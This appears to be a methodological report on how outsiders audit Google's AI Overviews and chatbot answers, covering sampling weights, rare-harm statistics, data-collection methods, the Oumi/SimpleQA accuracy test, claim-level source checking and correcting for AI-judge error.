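Grossman and colleagues found that AI answers appeared for 4.8% of searches that had started trending in the past five days and 12.7% of older trending searches. An auditor who collects new trends from Google every day and runs them immediately is therefore testing them when Google is less likely to show an AI answer.

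Grossman and colleagues consider the 51.5% for ORCAS their most representative figure for real users. It is probably the best figure in the table, but it gives every distinct search equal weight, however often people make it, and the most common searches may trigger fewer answers than the rest. When Xu and colleagues removed repeated searches from their data, their trigger rate rose from 13.7% to 16.0%, so repeated searches triggered answers less often. If the same is true of Google as a whole, fewer than half of all searches brought up an AI Overview in December 2025. The share may be higher by now. Aral and colleagues found that the rate for identical searches in the United States rose from 42% in 2024 to 67% in 2025.

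### Turning a slanted sample into an estimate

Auditors can partly correct for a slanted sample by dividing searches into groups, or strata, and weighting each group by its share of what people see. For an error rate, the estimate is:

error rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + Wₖpₖ

Here p is the share of tested answers in a stratum that were wrong, and W is the stratum's weight, its share of all the AI answers that people see. The weights add up to 1. How much a stratum counts therefore doesn't depend on how many of its searches an auditor tests. An auditor can test a thousand questions about medicines and only a hundred about football without giving medicines extra weight in the result.

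The overall error rate has to weight each type of search by its share of answers, which can be very different from its share of searches. Questions were 7.6% of the searches that Xu and colleagues ran, but they produced 2,716 of the 7,583 AI Overviews, or 36%. Suppose 5% of the answers to questions and 10% of the answers to other searches were wrong. The overall error rate would be 0.36 × 5% + 0.64 × 10%, or 8.2%. Weighting by shares of searches would give 9.6%.

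Google can answer the same search differently each time, so an auditor may want to run each search several times. But ten answers to one search are not ten independent pieces of evidence, so repeated runs need separate treatment. Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 searches twice at the same moment and compared the sources in each pair of AI Overviews. The average overlap was 0.66, on a scale from 0 (no shared sources) to 1 (identical sets), compared with 0.78 for ordinary search results.

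Statisticians call a group of related observations like this a cluster. If an auditor runs each search m times, the number of independent answers that the sample is worth is roughly:

effective sample = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The correlation r is 0 if two answers to the same search are no more alike in their errors than answers to different searches, and 1 if they are always both right or both wrong. With 1,000 searches, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 answers are worth about 1,800. An auditor can avoid estimating r by averaging the runs of each search first and then treating the search as the unit:

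(standard error)² = sum over strata of W² × s² ÷ n

In this formula, n is the number of different searches in the stratum and s² is the variance of their averages. To estimate an overall error rate, it is usually better to spend the budget on more searches than on more runs of each search, and to repeat only a small subset to measure how much the answers vary between runs.

Different searches can also form a cluster. One trend in the archive of Urman and colleagues contains a dozen searches about a single match between Manchester United and the Norwegian club Bodø/Glimt, including "man united", "man utd" and "man u". If Google has the wrong score, its answers to all of them may be wrong. Grossman and colleagues limited this problem by running only the main search and one randomly chosen variant for each trend.

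None of these formulas helps if the weights are wrong. Outsiders have to estimate the weights from panels, published trends or old logs, and testing more searches does not reduce the error in those estimates. An auditor can at least report the result for each stratum and recalculate the total under several plausible sets of weights. Readers should be told if the conclusion changes with the weights. Reporting each stratum also lets other people reweight the results later. The calculation above was possible only because Xu and colleagues published their trigger rates by type of search.

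### Measuring rare harms

Rare harms need far larger samples than ordinary errors. Suppose that one AI answer in 10,000 would seriously endanger a person who followed it. An auditor who graded 30,000 random answers would expect to find three, but would have a 5% chance of finding none:

(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

An auditor who finds no dangerous answers in a sample of 30,000 can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A service that handles billions of searches a day could still produce many dangerous answers within that limit.

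Estimating the rate takes even more work than putting a limit on it. For rare events, the standard error as a fraction of the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of cases found. Reducing that fraction to 20% requires about 25 cases, or about 250,000 graded answers if the rate is 1 in 10,000. The 95% range would still run from roughly 0.6 to 1.4 per 10,000. If 13.7% of searches trigger an AI answer, an auditor would need to run 1.8 million searches to collect that many. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews in 40 days. At that pace, collecting 250,000 would take more than three and a half years, and Google would have replaced the model several times by then.

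The numbers improve greatly if the auditor knows where to look. Suppose that 1% of searches account for 90% of the dangerous answers, that the auditor can recognise those searches in advance, and that AI answers appear equally often for all searches. The rate of dangerous answers among the risky searches is then:

0.90 × (1/10,000) ÷ 0.01 = 0.9%

At that rate, about 2,750 answers are enough for a 20% standard error. A small research team can test that many, which is a good reason to make risky topics a much larger share of the sample than they are of traffic.

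But the other 10% of the harm goes unmeasured. It is spread across 99% of searches at a rate of about 1 in 99,000, and estimating that rate with the same precision would take some 2.5 million answers. If the auditor tested 30,000 of these other answers and found nothing dangerous, the upper limit on the rate would again be about 1 in 10,000, so there could still be slightly more harm outside the risky group than inside it. A targeted audit can therefore support a claim about the searches it targeted, but it provides little evidence about the total harm.

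Risky searches are also hard to recognise. Hu and colleagues started with searches that contained "baby", "babies", "pregnant" or "pregnancy". They dropped those with fewer than three words and used a language model to remove searches about songs, celebrities and animals. This is a sensible way to find pregnancy and baby-care searches, but it would miss "fever in a newborn", which contains none of the four words. An auditor who also tests a modest random sample of all other searches has some chance of noticing a kind of harm that nobody thought to look for.

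### Are there 57 million wrong answers an hour?

After The New York Times published Oumi's results, TechSpot reported that Google's users could be seeing more than 57 million inaccurate answers every hour. The Times itself had written "tens of millions". TechSpot's figure assumes that every search shows an AI Overview and that one in ten Overviews is wrong.

Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that AI Overviews appear on half of searches and used the 9% error rate that Oumi measured, which gave 616 million wrong answers a day. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) warns that the hourly figures are hard to pin down. They depend heavily on the trigger rate:

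| Error rate | Searches with an AI Overview | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 57 million |
| 9% | 100% | 51 million |
| 9% | 67% | 34 million |
| 9% | 50% | 26 million |
| 9% | 13.7% | 7 million |

The 13.7% trigger rate comes from a sample in which half the searches were about sport, and the 67% rate from one in which two-thirds were questions. Both samples cover only US searches, while the 5 trillion searches are worldwide. The true rate is probably between these two rates, but there is no particular reason to choose the midpoint. The number of searches is also uncertain. Aral and colleagues cite 16 billion a day, or 5.8 trillion a year, which would raise every figure in the table by about 17%.

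The error rate is a bigger problem because nobody has measured it on a representative set of searches. Oumi describes the SimpleQA questions as challenging, so ordinary searches may produce fewer errors. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no AI Overview appeared, so its results may include answers that Google shows only occasionally, and those could be less reliable. On the other hand, Oumi counted an overview as correct if it got the requested fact right, even if something else in it was wrong.

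Oumi replied to Google's criticism of the questions by pointing out that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. This reasonably answers the complaint that SimpleQA contains mistakes, but it doesn't address the complaint that people search for other things, since Google's version reuses about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions.

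Multiplying a single error rate by a single trigger rate also assumes that answers are equally reliable for every kind of search. An error rate for obscure facts may not apply to "how" questions, for which AI Overviews appear most of the time. The total could be well below 7 million an hour if real searches are much easier than SimpleQA. It could also be as high as TechSpot reported. A trigger rate of 67% and the 15% error rate that Oumi found in October 2025 give a total of 57 million an hour.

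## How do outsiders collect the answers that people see?

After auditors choose their searches, they have to record what the search engine shows people who run those searches. They can write a program to run the searches, pay a company to run them, or ask real users to share what appears on their screens.

### Running the searches with a crawler

Xu and colleagues built a crawler, a program that opens web pages and saves their contents. It runs an ordinary copy of Google Chrome on Amazon's servers in northern Virginia. To make Google less likely to block it, the crawler starts a fresh browser for each search, types the words one character at a time with random pauses, and hides the setting that marks the browser as automated. If Google shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, the crawler puts the search back in the queue instead of trying to solve the puzzle, and tries again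 later, up to 20 times.

Google keeps changing the page's underlying code, so the crawler finds the AI Overview by looking for the small icon beside the words "AI Overview". It then clicks "Show more" to expand long answers, which Google cuts short by default, and saves the full text, the citations and the other links on the first page.

The crawler also downloads the cited pages, but Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, which often require a login or block programs. These platforms made up 14.2% of the citations. About 60% of the claims that the researchers could not match to a source came from AI Overviews that cited at least one of these platforms, so the uncollected pages may have supported some of those claims.

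Other pages changed before the crawler reached them. In the climate category, only 48% of claims agreed with the cited pages. Most of these searches were about the weather, and the forecasts had often advanced by hours or days by the time the crawler saved them. An auditor who wants to check whether sources support an answer should save the cited pages within minutes of the answer.

The crawler recorded only what a logged-out desktop user in Virginia would have seen. Google may answer differently for people who are logged in, use a phone or live elsewhere, and Xu and colleagues limit their findings to the United States. The Virginia location is also worth checking, because Hannák and colleagues once got British results from machines they rented in an Amazon data centre there.

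### Buying results pages

Companies such as SerpApi sell copies of results pages. The customer sends a search and a location, and the service returns the page's contents as structured data, with any AI Overview in a separate field. Aral and colleagues used SerpApi to collect 2.84 million results. Xu and colleagues' crawler, which ran about 1,400 searches a day, would have needed more than five years to collect that many.

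The location in such a study is only a setting in the request. Aral and colleagues describe no test in their methods of whether Google treated each request as coming from the chosen country. They found AI Overviews on 7.4% of searches from Iceland, while most countries with AI Overviews had rates between 55% and 70%. Google may really have shown few AI Overviews in Iceland, or the simulated location may not have worked properly. All the searches were in English, so the figure is weak evidence of what Icelanders see when they search in Icelandic. A few people in Reykjavik could check the result by running a hundred of the searches themselves.

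Auditors also need to check that the service captured the whole page. If the data contain no AI Overview, either Google didn't show one or the service missed it, and missing citations are ambiguous in the same way. Aral and colleagues found citations in 92% of AI Overviews on other subjects but only 50% of those about Covid, and they treat this as a choice by Google. They may be right, but Xu and colleagues found at least one citation in every AI Overview they recorded a few months later. Either Google changed the product between the two studies, or the service lost some citations in the earlier one.

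A failed search can look like a successful one. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, quotes a developer at a rank tracker, a service that monitors where websites appear in search results. He had received pages from Google that loaded normally and had the right title but contained no results. A program that checked only whether the page had loaded would record such a page as a search without an AI answer. Saving screenshots for a random sample of searches would show how often this happens.

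### Recording what real users see

Crawlers and results-page services can run any search, but they cannot show which searches people make. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used a month of browsing records from 900 American adults. They belonged to a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits from a random sample of home addresses, and had installed an app that logged every web address they visited. According to Pew's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, 1,102 people from an earlier survey were still on the tracking panel in March 2025. Of these, 992 agreed to let Ipsos share their individual records, and 900 of them were active that month. Pew weighted the results to match the adult population.

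The address of a Google results page contains the search terms but not what Google displayed. Pew therefore paid a scraping service to run all 68,879 unique searches again between April 7 and 17. An AI summary appeared for 12,593 of them (18%). In March, 58% of participants had made at least one of these searches that produced a summary. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those of ten words or more. The typical summary was 67 words long, and 88% of summaries cited at least three sources.

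People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

Pew collected the results pages between one and seven weeks after people made the searches, so it cannot tell whether a given person saw a summary or what the summary said. The delay also affects the count of clicks. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link on the results page it collected in April. If Google had dropped that link in the meantime, Pew would have recorded the person as leaving Google for some other site.

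Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a browser extension that recorded each results page as it appeared. The extension logged whether the page had an AI Overview, where the Overview was on the page, and what the person clicked. They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and followed each for up to two weeks.

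Among participants whose pages the extension didn't change, 28% of searches with an AI Overview led to a click on an outside website, compared with 50% of searches without one. Both figures are more than three times Pew's, although the ratio between them is about the same as in Pew's data. Pew's delayed matching probably explains part of the difference. The samples also differed, since Pew tracked phones as well as computers, while Agarwal and Sen's extension worked only in Chrome on a desktop.

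Neither comparison proves that AI answers reduce clicks, because the searches that trigger them differ from other searches. Agarwal and Sen tested this directly by having the extension hide AI Overviews from 374 randomly chosen participants. On searches where an AI Overview would have appeared, clicks on outside websites rose from 0.38 to 0.61 per search, and they barely changed on other searches.

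An AI Overview appeared in about 42% of the searches in their data. This rate is better evidence of what people encounter than one from a list such as ORCAS, because each search counts as often as people made it. But participants had to use Google and Chrome as their main search engine and browser, and to have visited at least 25 websites in the previous 20 days, so the figure describes fairly active desktop users. It is more than twice Pew's 18%, but the gap is a poor measure of growth because the two studies were ten months apart and covered different people and devices.

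The experiment also showed how hard it is to study a product that people would not choose. The extension sent every search by a third group of 295 participants to AI Mode. Many uninstalled the extension or installed another one to get around it. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than most people do, and Agarwal and Sen treat the results for this group as exploratory.

Other projects save more of what people see. Northeastern University's National Internet Observatory uses a browser extension to collect web usage data and snapshots of pages from volunteers. The snapshots preserve the wording of an answer, which Pew's list of addresses could not. *Join the study*, from the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern, asks people to install an extension for ten days that copies pages from Google, ChatGPT and Gemini, so it can capture chatbot answers as well. A Princeton University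 study of smartphone search requires participants to be logged in to Google and to remove the Google app, presumably because an extension cannot record what people do in an app. All studies that rely on extensions have this gap.

Copies of people's results pages are at least as sensitive as search logs. Agarwal and Sen required participants to let the extension run in incognito windows, which people often open for searches they want to keep private. Xu and colleagues could publish their data for others to check, but researchers who collect real people's pages usually can't share most of what they collect.

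### Why testing the model is not testing the product

A cheaper way to get answers from a language model is through a developer interface, or API, which accepts a question from a program and returns text. Companies sell programmers this access to their models. Many audits of AI systems use an API because it is fast and lets the tester specify the model. But an API does not provide the same product that people use on the company's website.

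The website may add hidden instructions, filters or other search tools, or use a different model. Some features exist only on the website. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes a ChatGPT health feature that turns on when the system detects a personal health question. The feature can use the person's medical records if they have connected them.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, measured how much the answers on chatbot websites differ from those returned by the companies' APIs. They took 117 shopping questions that real people had asked chatbots and put each one to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites three times. Within a fraction of a second of capturing each answer, they sent the same question to the company's API. On average, the two answers shared only 12.0% of their cited websites for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

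Some of this difference is ordinary variation. When the researchers asked the ChatGPT website the same question twice, a few hours apart, the answers shared 26.0% of their websites, compared with 29.8% for Gemini. The overlap between website and API was about half the overlap between these repeated answers. Gemini's API was also 44 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube, and 29 points more likely to cite Reddit. An auditor who used the API would greatly overstate how often Gemini's users see those sites.

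Business deals may also affect ChatGPT's website and API differently. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared the news sources cited through each. The Decoder reports that welt.de and bild.de, which belong to OpenAI's licensing partner Axel Springer, made up about 13% of references on the website and 2% through the API. Whether or not the licence caused this difference, auditors who tested only the API would have missed most of those citations.

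A chatbot's answers can differ between its website and its API even without a web search. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, gave identical test questions to seven chatbot systems and their closest API equivalents. They turned web search off, or asked Gemini not to use it. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Rankings sometimes reversed. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but lost to it on the website. Neither adding publicly circulated copies of the websites' hidden instructions nor changing the API's settings closed the accuracy gap.

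In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) also found more moderation on chatbot websites than through APIs. One AI judge classified 18% of replies to sensitive statements on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites as moderated, compared with 13% and 9% through their respective APIs.

None of these studies can show exactly why the versions differ, because outsiders cannot confirm that both use the same model. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the logged-out ChatGPT website which model it was, it named one, but they could not verify the answer. An API can still be useful for studying how a system produces an answer. For each question, ChatGPT's API returned a list of about 37 pages that its search had found, and the answer cited about three of them.

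An API is an even weaker substitute for AI Overviews. Google sells access to Gemini with a search tool attached, but AI Overviews come from a custom model built into the search engine, so an auditor has to collect them from the results page.

### How Google has made collection harder

In January 2025, Google Search began to require JavaScript, the programming language that web pages run inside a browser. Until then, a simple program could request a results page and read its text. Now the program has to run a full browser or imitate one convincingly, which takes more computing power per search.

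On September 14, 2025, Google removed a setting that displayed 100 results on one page. Collecting the top 100 now took ten requests instead of one, and PPC Land reports that the marketing-data company Semrush confirmed a tenfold rise in its costs. SerpApi found a workaround, but Google restricted it within weeks. AI Overviews appear on the first page, so auditors can still collect them with one request. Finding out where the cited pages rank is now more expensive, because many of them are not on the first page and checking the full top 100 takes ten requests per search.

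The most recent change affects the links in search results. These used to contain the address of the page they led to, so a program could read the address without opening the page. Google now replaces many of these addresses with coded google.com/goto links, which send the user to the page through Google. Users first noticed the links in June 2026, and Google confirmed the rollout on August 26. Google mentioned "evolving forms of abuse" in its statement but did not name scraping. Practical Ecommerce reported that Google planned to extend the links to most logged-out users, which would include nearly all crawlers.

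Companies that collect search results disagree about whether the links can be decoded without asking Google. Derek Perkins, who runs the rank tracker Nozzle, told followers that nobody can do this, and that resolving every link in a five-page ranking takes 500 to 1,000 requests. SerpApi (2026), which Google has sued over scraping, says the address is still inside the link in a format it can decode, though it lists its AI Overview service among those affected. The two companies may have looked at different versions of the links, since SerpApi also reports that the format varies. Both sell search data, so neither is neutral.

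The change affects research on an answer's sources much more than research on its text. Auditors can still record whether an AI Overview appears and what it says, so studies of trigger rates and accuracy can continue as before. Studies that check whether sources support an answer already have to open the cited pages, and the new links only send them through Google first. The extra work falls mainly on studies that count which websites Google cites, which previously didn't need to visit those sites. The pages with AI Overviews in Xu and colleagues' data contained 61,212 citations and 241,710 other links. If each link needed its own request, resolving them all would take about 303,000 requests, more than five times the number of searches in the study. Auditors could reduce that number with a lookup table if Google always used the same code for the same page, but PPC Land did not find out whether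 it does.

Google can also limit how fast anyone follows the links, and it may count each visit as a click. If so, an auditor who followed thousands of links could distort the traffic figures that website owners see and reveal to Google that a program was following them.

Small audits are still possible. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran 351 Google searches on September 4 and 5, just over a week after Google confirmed the change. They recovered 134 AI Overviews and identified cited websites for 120 of them. Comparisons over time are more doubtful. Nozzle discarded pages with the new links during the months of testing, so its records for that period may underrepresent some kinds of pages. An auditor who buys historical data should ask the seller what it discarded.

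| | Own crawler | Results-page service | Real users' browsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High to build and maintain, low per search | A fee per search, little to build | High, for recruitment, payment and software |
| Realism | Logged-out user with no history | Usually a logged-out user in a simulated location | What people saw, if the tool saves the page |
| Coverage | Any search, from a few places | Any search, from almost any country | Only searches that participants make, usually in one country |
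| Privacy | Little risk | Little risk, unless the searches come from real people | Sensitive records that require consent |
| Ease of blocking | Easy | Easy, though the company may find a way around it | Harder, because the searches are genuine |

Google still has some power over studies of real users. Agarwal and Sen distributed their extension through Google's Chrome Web Store, so it had to pass Google's review first. Google can also stop an extension from recognising an AI Overview by changing the results page's code.

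These methods work better together. A browser extension could apply the paired controls used in earlier search audits to AI answers. It would save the page a person saw and immediately run the same search twice more in clean browsers. If the person's answer differed from the two clean copies only slightly more than the copies differed from each other, auditors could collect most answers with crawlers and use a panel mainly to learn what people search for.

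## How is an answer judged right or wrong, and how often is it wrong?

An auditor has to measure separately whether an answer is accurate and whether its sources support it. Accuracy is easiest to test on questions with one short, settled answer, but an auditor can test source support on any answer with links.

Oumi's test for The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026, measured whether answers were correct and whether their links supported them. In the February 2026 round, 91% of the answers were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their links.

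### The Oumi test

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* how OpenAI built SimpleQA, the benchmark that Oumi used. A paid trainer wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). A second trainer answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. The first trainer also had to judge at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models wrong, so the benchmark is harder than a random set of factual questions.

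Oumi typed each question into Google with an automated browser, expanded the AI Overview, took a screenshot and converted it to text. GPT-5 then checked whether the text contained the SimpleQA answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked each sentence against the linked passages. According to the Times article reprinted in The Star, 85% of answers were correct in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the hardest questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

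Oumi reports that it ran 4,326 searches but scored only 1,609 answers in the Gemini 3 round, or 37% of the questions. It left out a question if no AI Overview appeared after several tries, or if any link did not lead to a specific passage that it could find. The sampling error on 1,609 answers is only about 1.4 percentage points either way, but it is harder to know whether the excluded questions would have had the same error rate.

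The comparison of source support over time rests on a much smaller group, the 158 questions that Oumi could score in both rounds:

| | All scored answers, February 2026 | Shared questions, October 2025 | Shared questions, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,609 | 158 | 158 |
| Wrong | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, fully supported | 39% | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 52% | 37% | 56% |

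The 37% and 56% are shares of all answers, though the Times reported them as shares of correct answers. Among correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%.

The improvement in accuracy on the shared questions is about eight answers. Some of those might have changed without a new model, because Google rewrites its answers constantly. When Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for the same search on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases. The drop in source support involves about 30 answers, so it is harder to attribute to chance. But a single unsupported sentence fails an answer, so part of the drop could be because Gemini 3 wrote longer answers.

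### Google's objections

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that people don't search for the things it asks about, and that Oumi used one AI to grade another. The second objection is correct, for the reasons given in the section on sampling. Maarten Sap, a language-technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called that objection "somewhat valid" in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, though he approved of testing the product through its ordinary page.

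SimpleQA contains some wrong answers. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, examined the mismatches, and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. Sometimes reputable websites disagreed, and sometimes the question had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. If Google gave a true answer to every faulty question and Oumi marked them all wrong, the real error rate would be about 6% instead of 9%.

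Google researchers found more problems when they made a corrected version, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They report that 119 of the original questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left, and they discarded 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The share is probably lower in the full benchmark, because when choosing between similar questions, the researchers kept ones that leading models had got wrong, which are more likely to be faulty.

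Oumi replied that Gemini models score about the same on both versions, but the corrections did affect scores. Resolving the conflicts and correcting the answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 58.4%. Haas and colleagues then removed some of the easiest remaining questions to keep the test difficult, which lowered the score to 55.6% and hid most of the corrections' effect.

The complaint about AI grading is weaker when applied to accuracy. Google named HallOumi as the grader, but HallOumi only checked the links. GPT-5 graded accuracy, and it was given the correct answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 grades from a similar ChatGPT-based grader and disagreed with two.

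AI Overviews may be harder to grade than the replies Wei and colleagues used. Haas and colleagues ran the SimpleQA grader ten times on each model reply in a set and read the replies whose grades varied most. The grader was inconsistent on longer replies with extra details and on replies claiming that the information did not exist. SimpleQA has a separate grade, "not attempted", for replies that neither give the answer nor contradict it. When Google said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, a grader could have chosen either "incorrect" or "not attempted".

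Allowing for sampling error and faulty questions, a reasonable estimate is that 5–10% of the scored AI Overviews got the requested fact wrong in February 2026. Google has replaced the model more than once since then.

Later tests have covered narrower subjects. *Does the Citation Matter? (2026)* grades the accuracy of medical AI Overviews against rubrics from physicians and measures how well the cited pages support them. Rubrics are useful for questions that have no single short answer. Rijo (2026), in *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds*, reports that the company Empirank checked 182 businesses recommended by OpenAI's system and found 24 incorrect claims and another 479 it could not confirm. If one in 20 of the unconfirmed claims were false, the number of errors would double. Auditors who use more realistic questions than SimpleQA's will often find claims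 they cannot confirm, and they should report these separately instead of counting them as right or wrong.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Before AI Overviews launched, Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found that AI search products often cited pages that did not support the statements they were cited for. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits that paper with introducing citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

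Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test of recall on the AI Overviews from their crawl. First, a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each answer into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that can be understood and checked alone. The model also had to replace pronouns with names, because a checker can't verify "It starts on Thursday" without the name of the event. It left out advice, opinions and vague predictions.

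One of their examples is an AI Overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, which the model split into 13 claims. Separate claims covered the dates, the venues, the time of each round and each broadcaster. The model included ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes among the broadcasters but missed ESPN, the first channel the answer named.

Two people checked the claims that Grok had extracted from 100 AI Overviews. They found only 24 faulty claims among 1,379, but also 273 facts that Grok had left out. The results therefore cover about 83% of the facts in the answers. If Grok tended to skip complicated statements, and if Google makes more mistakes in those, the measured error rate would be too low.

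Grok then received each answer's claims together with the full text of the cited pages, and gave every claim one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (one page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
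| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page says 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page says it loops around without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, and these made up 11.0% of 98,020 claims. The labels don't establish whether a claim is true. Coachella tickets may well have been on sale at AXS even though that claim was labeled omitted, and the page cited for a clear claim could be wrong.

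AI Overviews contained 13 claims on average. Only 41.9% of the Overviews had every claim supported, and 2.7% had fewer than half their claims supported. Someone who relies on a whole answer needs these per-answer rates rather than the per-claim rate, which is for judging a particular sentence.

A claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it, and the median answer cited eight pages. The study therefore did not measure citation precision. An answer with one source that supported every claim and seven irrelevant ones could get a perfect score, even though a reader who clicked a link at random would usually find nothing to confirm the answer.

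### What the 11% includes

Some of the unsupported claims may have had support on the social-media and video platforms that the crawler skipped. Of the 9,449 claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 came from answers that cited at least one such platform. If the missing posts and videos supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%:

(10,816 − 5,658) ÷ 98,020 ≈ 5.3%

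Xu and colleagues' own labels imply a higher floor than the one they give. About 1,430 of the 5,658 claims were incorrect, meaning a page Google cited contradicted them. If a YouTube video supported one of these claims, the sources would disagree and the label would change to ambiguous, which still counts as unsupported. Only the omitted claims could become supported, and moving all of them would leave a rate of about 6.7%. Considering only the problem of missing videos, the real rate is probably between 6.7% and 11.0%, since the videos are unlikely to have supported every omitted claim.

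Weather searches also inflated the rate of unsupported claims, because Google took its forecasts from live weather data and the crawler saved the cited pages later. Searches about school closures had the same problem, and removing them raised the share of supported claims in the jobs and education category from 76.9% to 87.7%.

Live information accounts for little of the overall rate of unsupported claims. The climate category, which was mostly weather, contained only 128 of the 7,583 AI Overviews. If those answers had the average number of claims, dropping all of them would lower the rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

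Oumi found that 33% of claims were unsupported, three times the rate in Xu and colleagues' study. Oumi compared the answers only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page. A fact two paragraphs below the linked passage would therefore count as unsupported only in Oumi's test. Oumi also appears to have judged whole sentences, since it counted about three claims per answer and Xu and colleagues counted 13. A sentence with four facts can then count as unsupported because of one of them. The subjects also differed, as Oumi used obscure questions from SimpleQA and Xu and colleagues used trending searches about sport.

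Oumi's stricter test better reflects how easily people can check an answer, because a reader who clicks a link and lands on a highlighted passage may not read the rest of the page. Checking the full page is better for finding out whether Google invented something. Neither method can establish which text the model used, because Google may give the model material that it does not show to users.

Poor source support can be a sign that an answer is wrong, but how reliable a sign depends on what the auditor counts. In Oumi's data, about half the claims in wrong answers were unsupported, compared with about a third in correct ones, a difference too small to help a reader much. *Retrieved but Not Read (2026)* found a far stronger relationship when it looked only at citations for the disputed fact. It tested seven configurations of search-using models on fact sheets that contained an outdated line.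 Of the models' citations for that fact, 1.4% misrepresented the source when the model handled the sheet correctly, compared with 58% when it missed the outdated line or approved the sheet.

### When one model grades another

Both studies relied on an AI judge, a language model that grades another system's output. Checking 98,020 claims by hand would be extremely slow. But an AI judge makes mistakes that do not simply cancel out.

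An auditor needs two numbers to correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks wrong. Specificity is the share of right answers that it marks right. The observed error rate combines the wrong answers that the judge catches with the right answers that it fails by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

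true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. That paper's version estimates the share of correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity swap roles here.

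Suppose a judge marks 9% of answers wrong, and it correctly grades 90% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and 97% of right answers (its specificity). The true error rate is (0.09 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or about 6.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 69 are wrong, and the judge flags 62 of them. It also flags 28 of the 931 right answers, so nearly a third of the 90 errors it reports are false alarms.

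Specificity matters most when errors are rare, because there are more right answers that could be wrongly flagged. The corrected rate in this example would be 9.0% with a specificity of 99%, but zero with a specificity of 91%, because false alarms alone could then account for every error the judge reported.

An imperfect judge also makes good and bad systems look more alike. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that passes 90% of right answers and catches 70% of wrong ones. A system with 90% accuracy would score 84% and one with 50% accuracy would score 60%, so the real gap of 40 points would shrink to 24.

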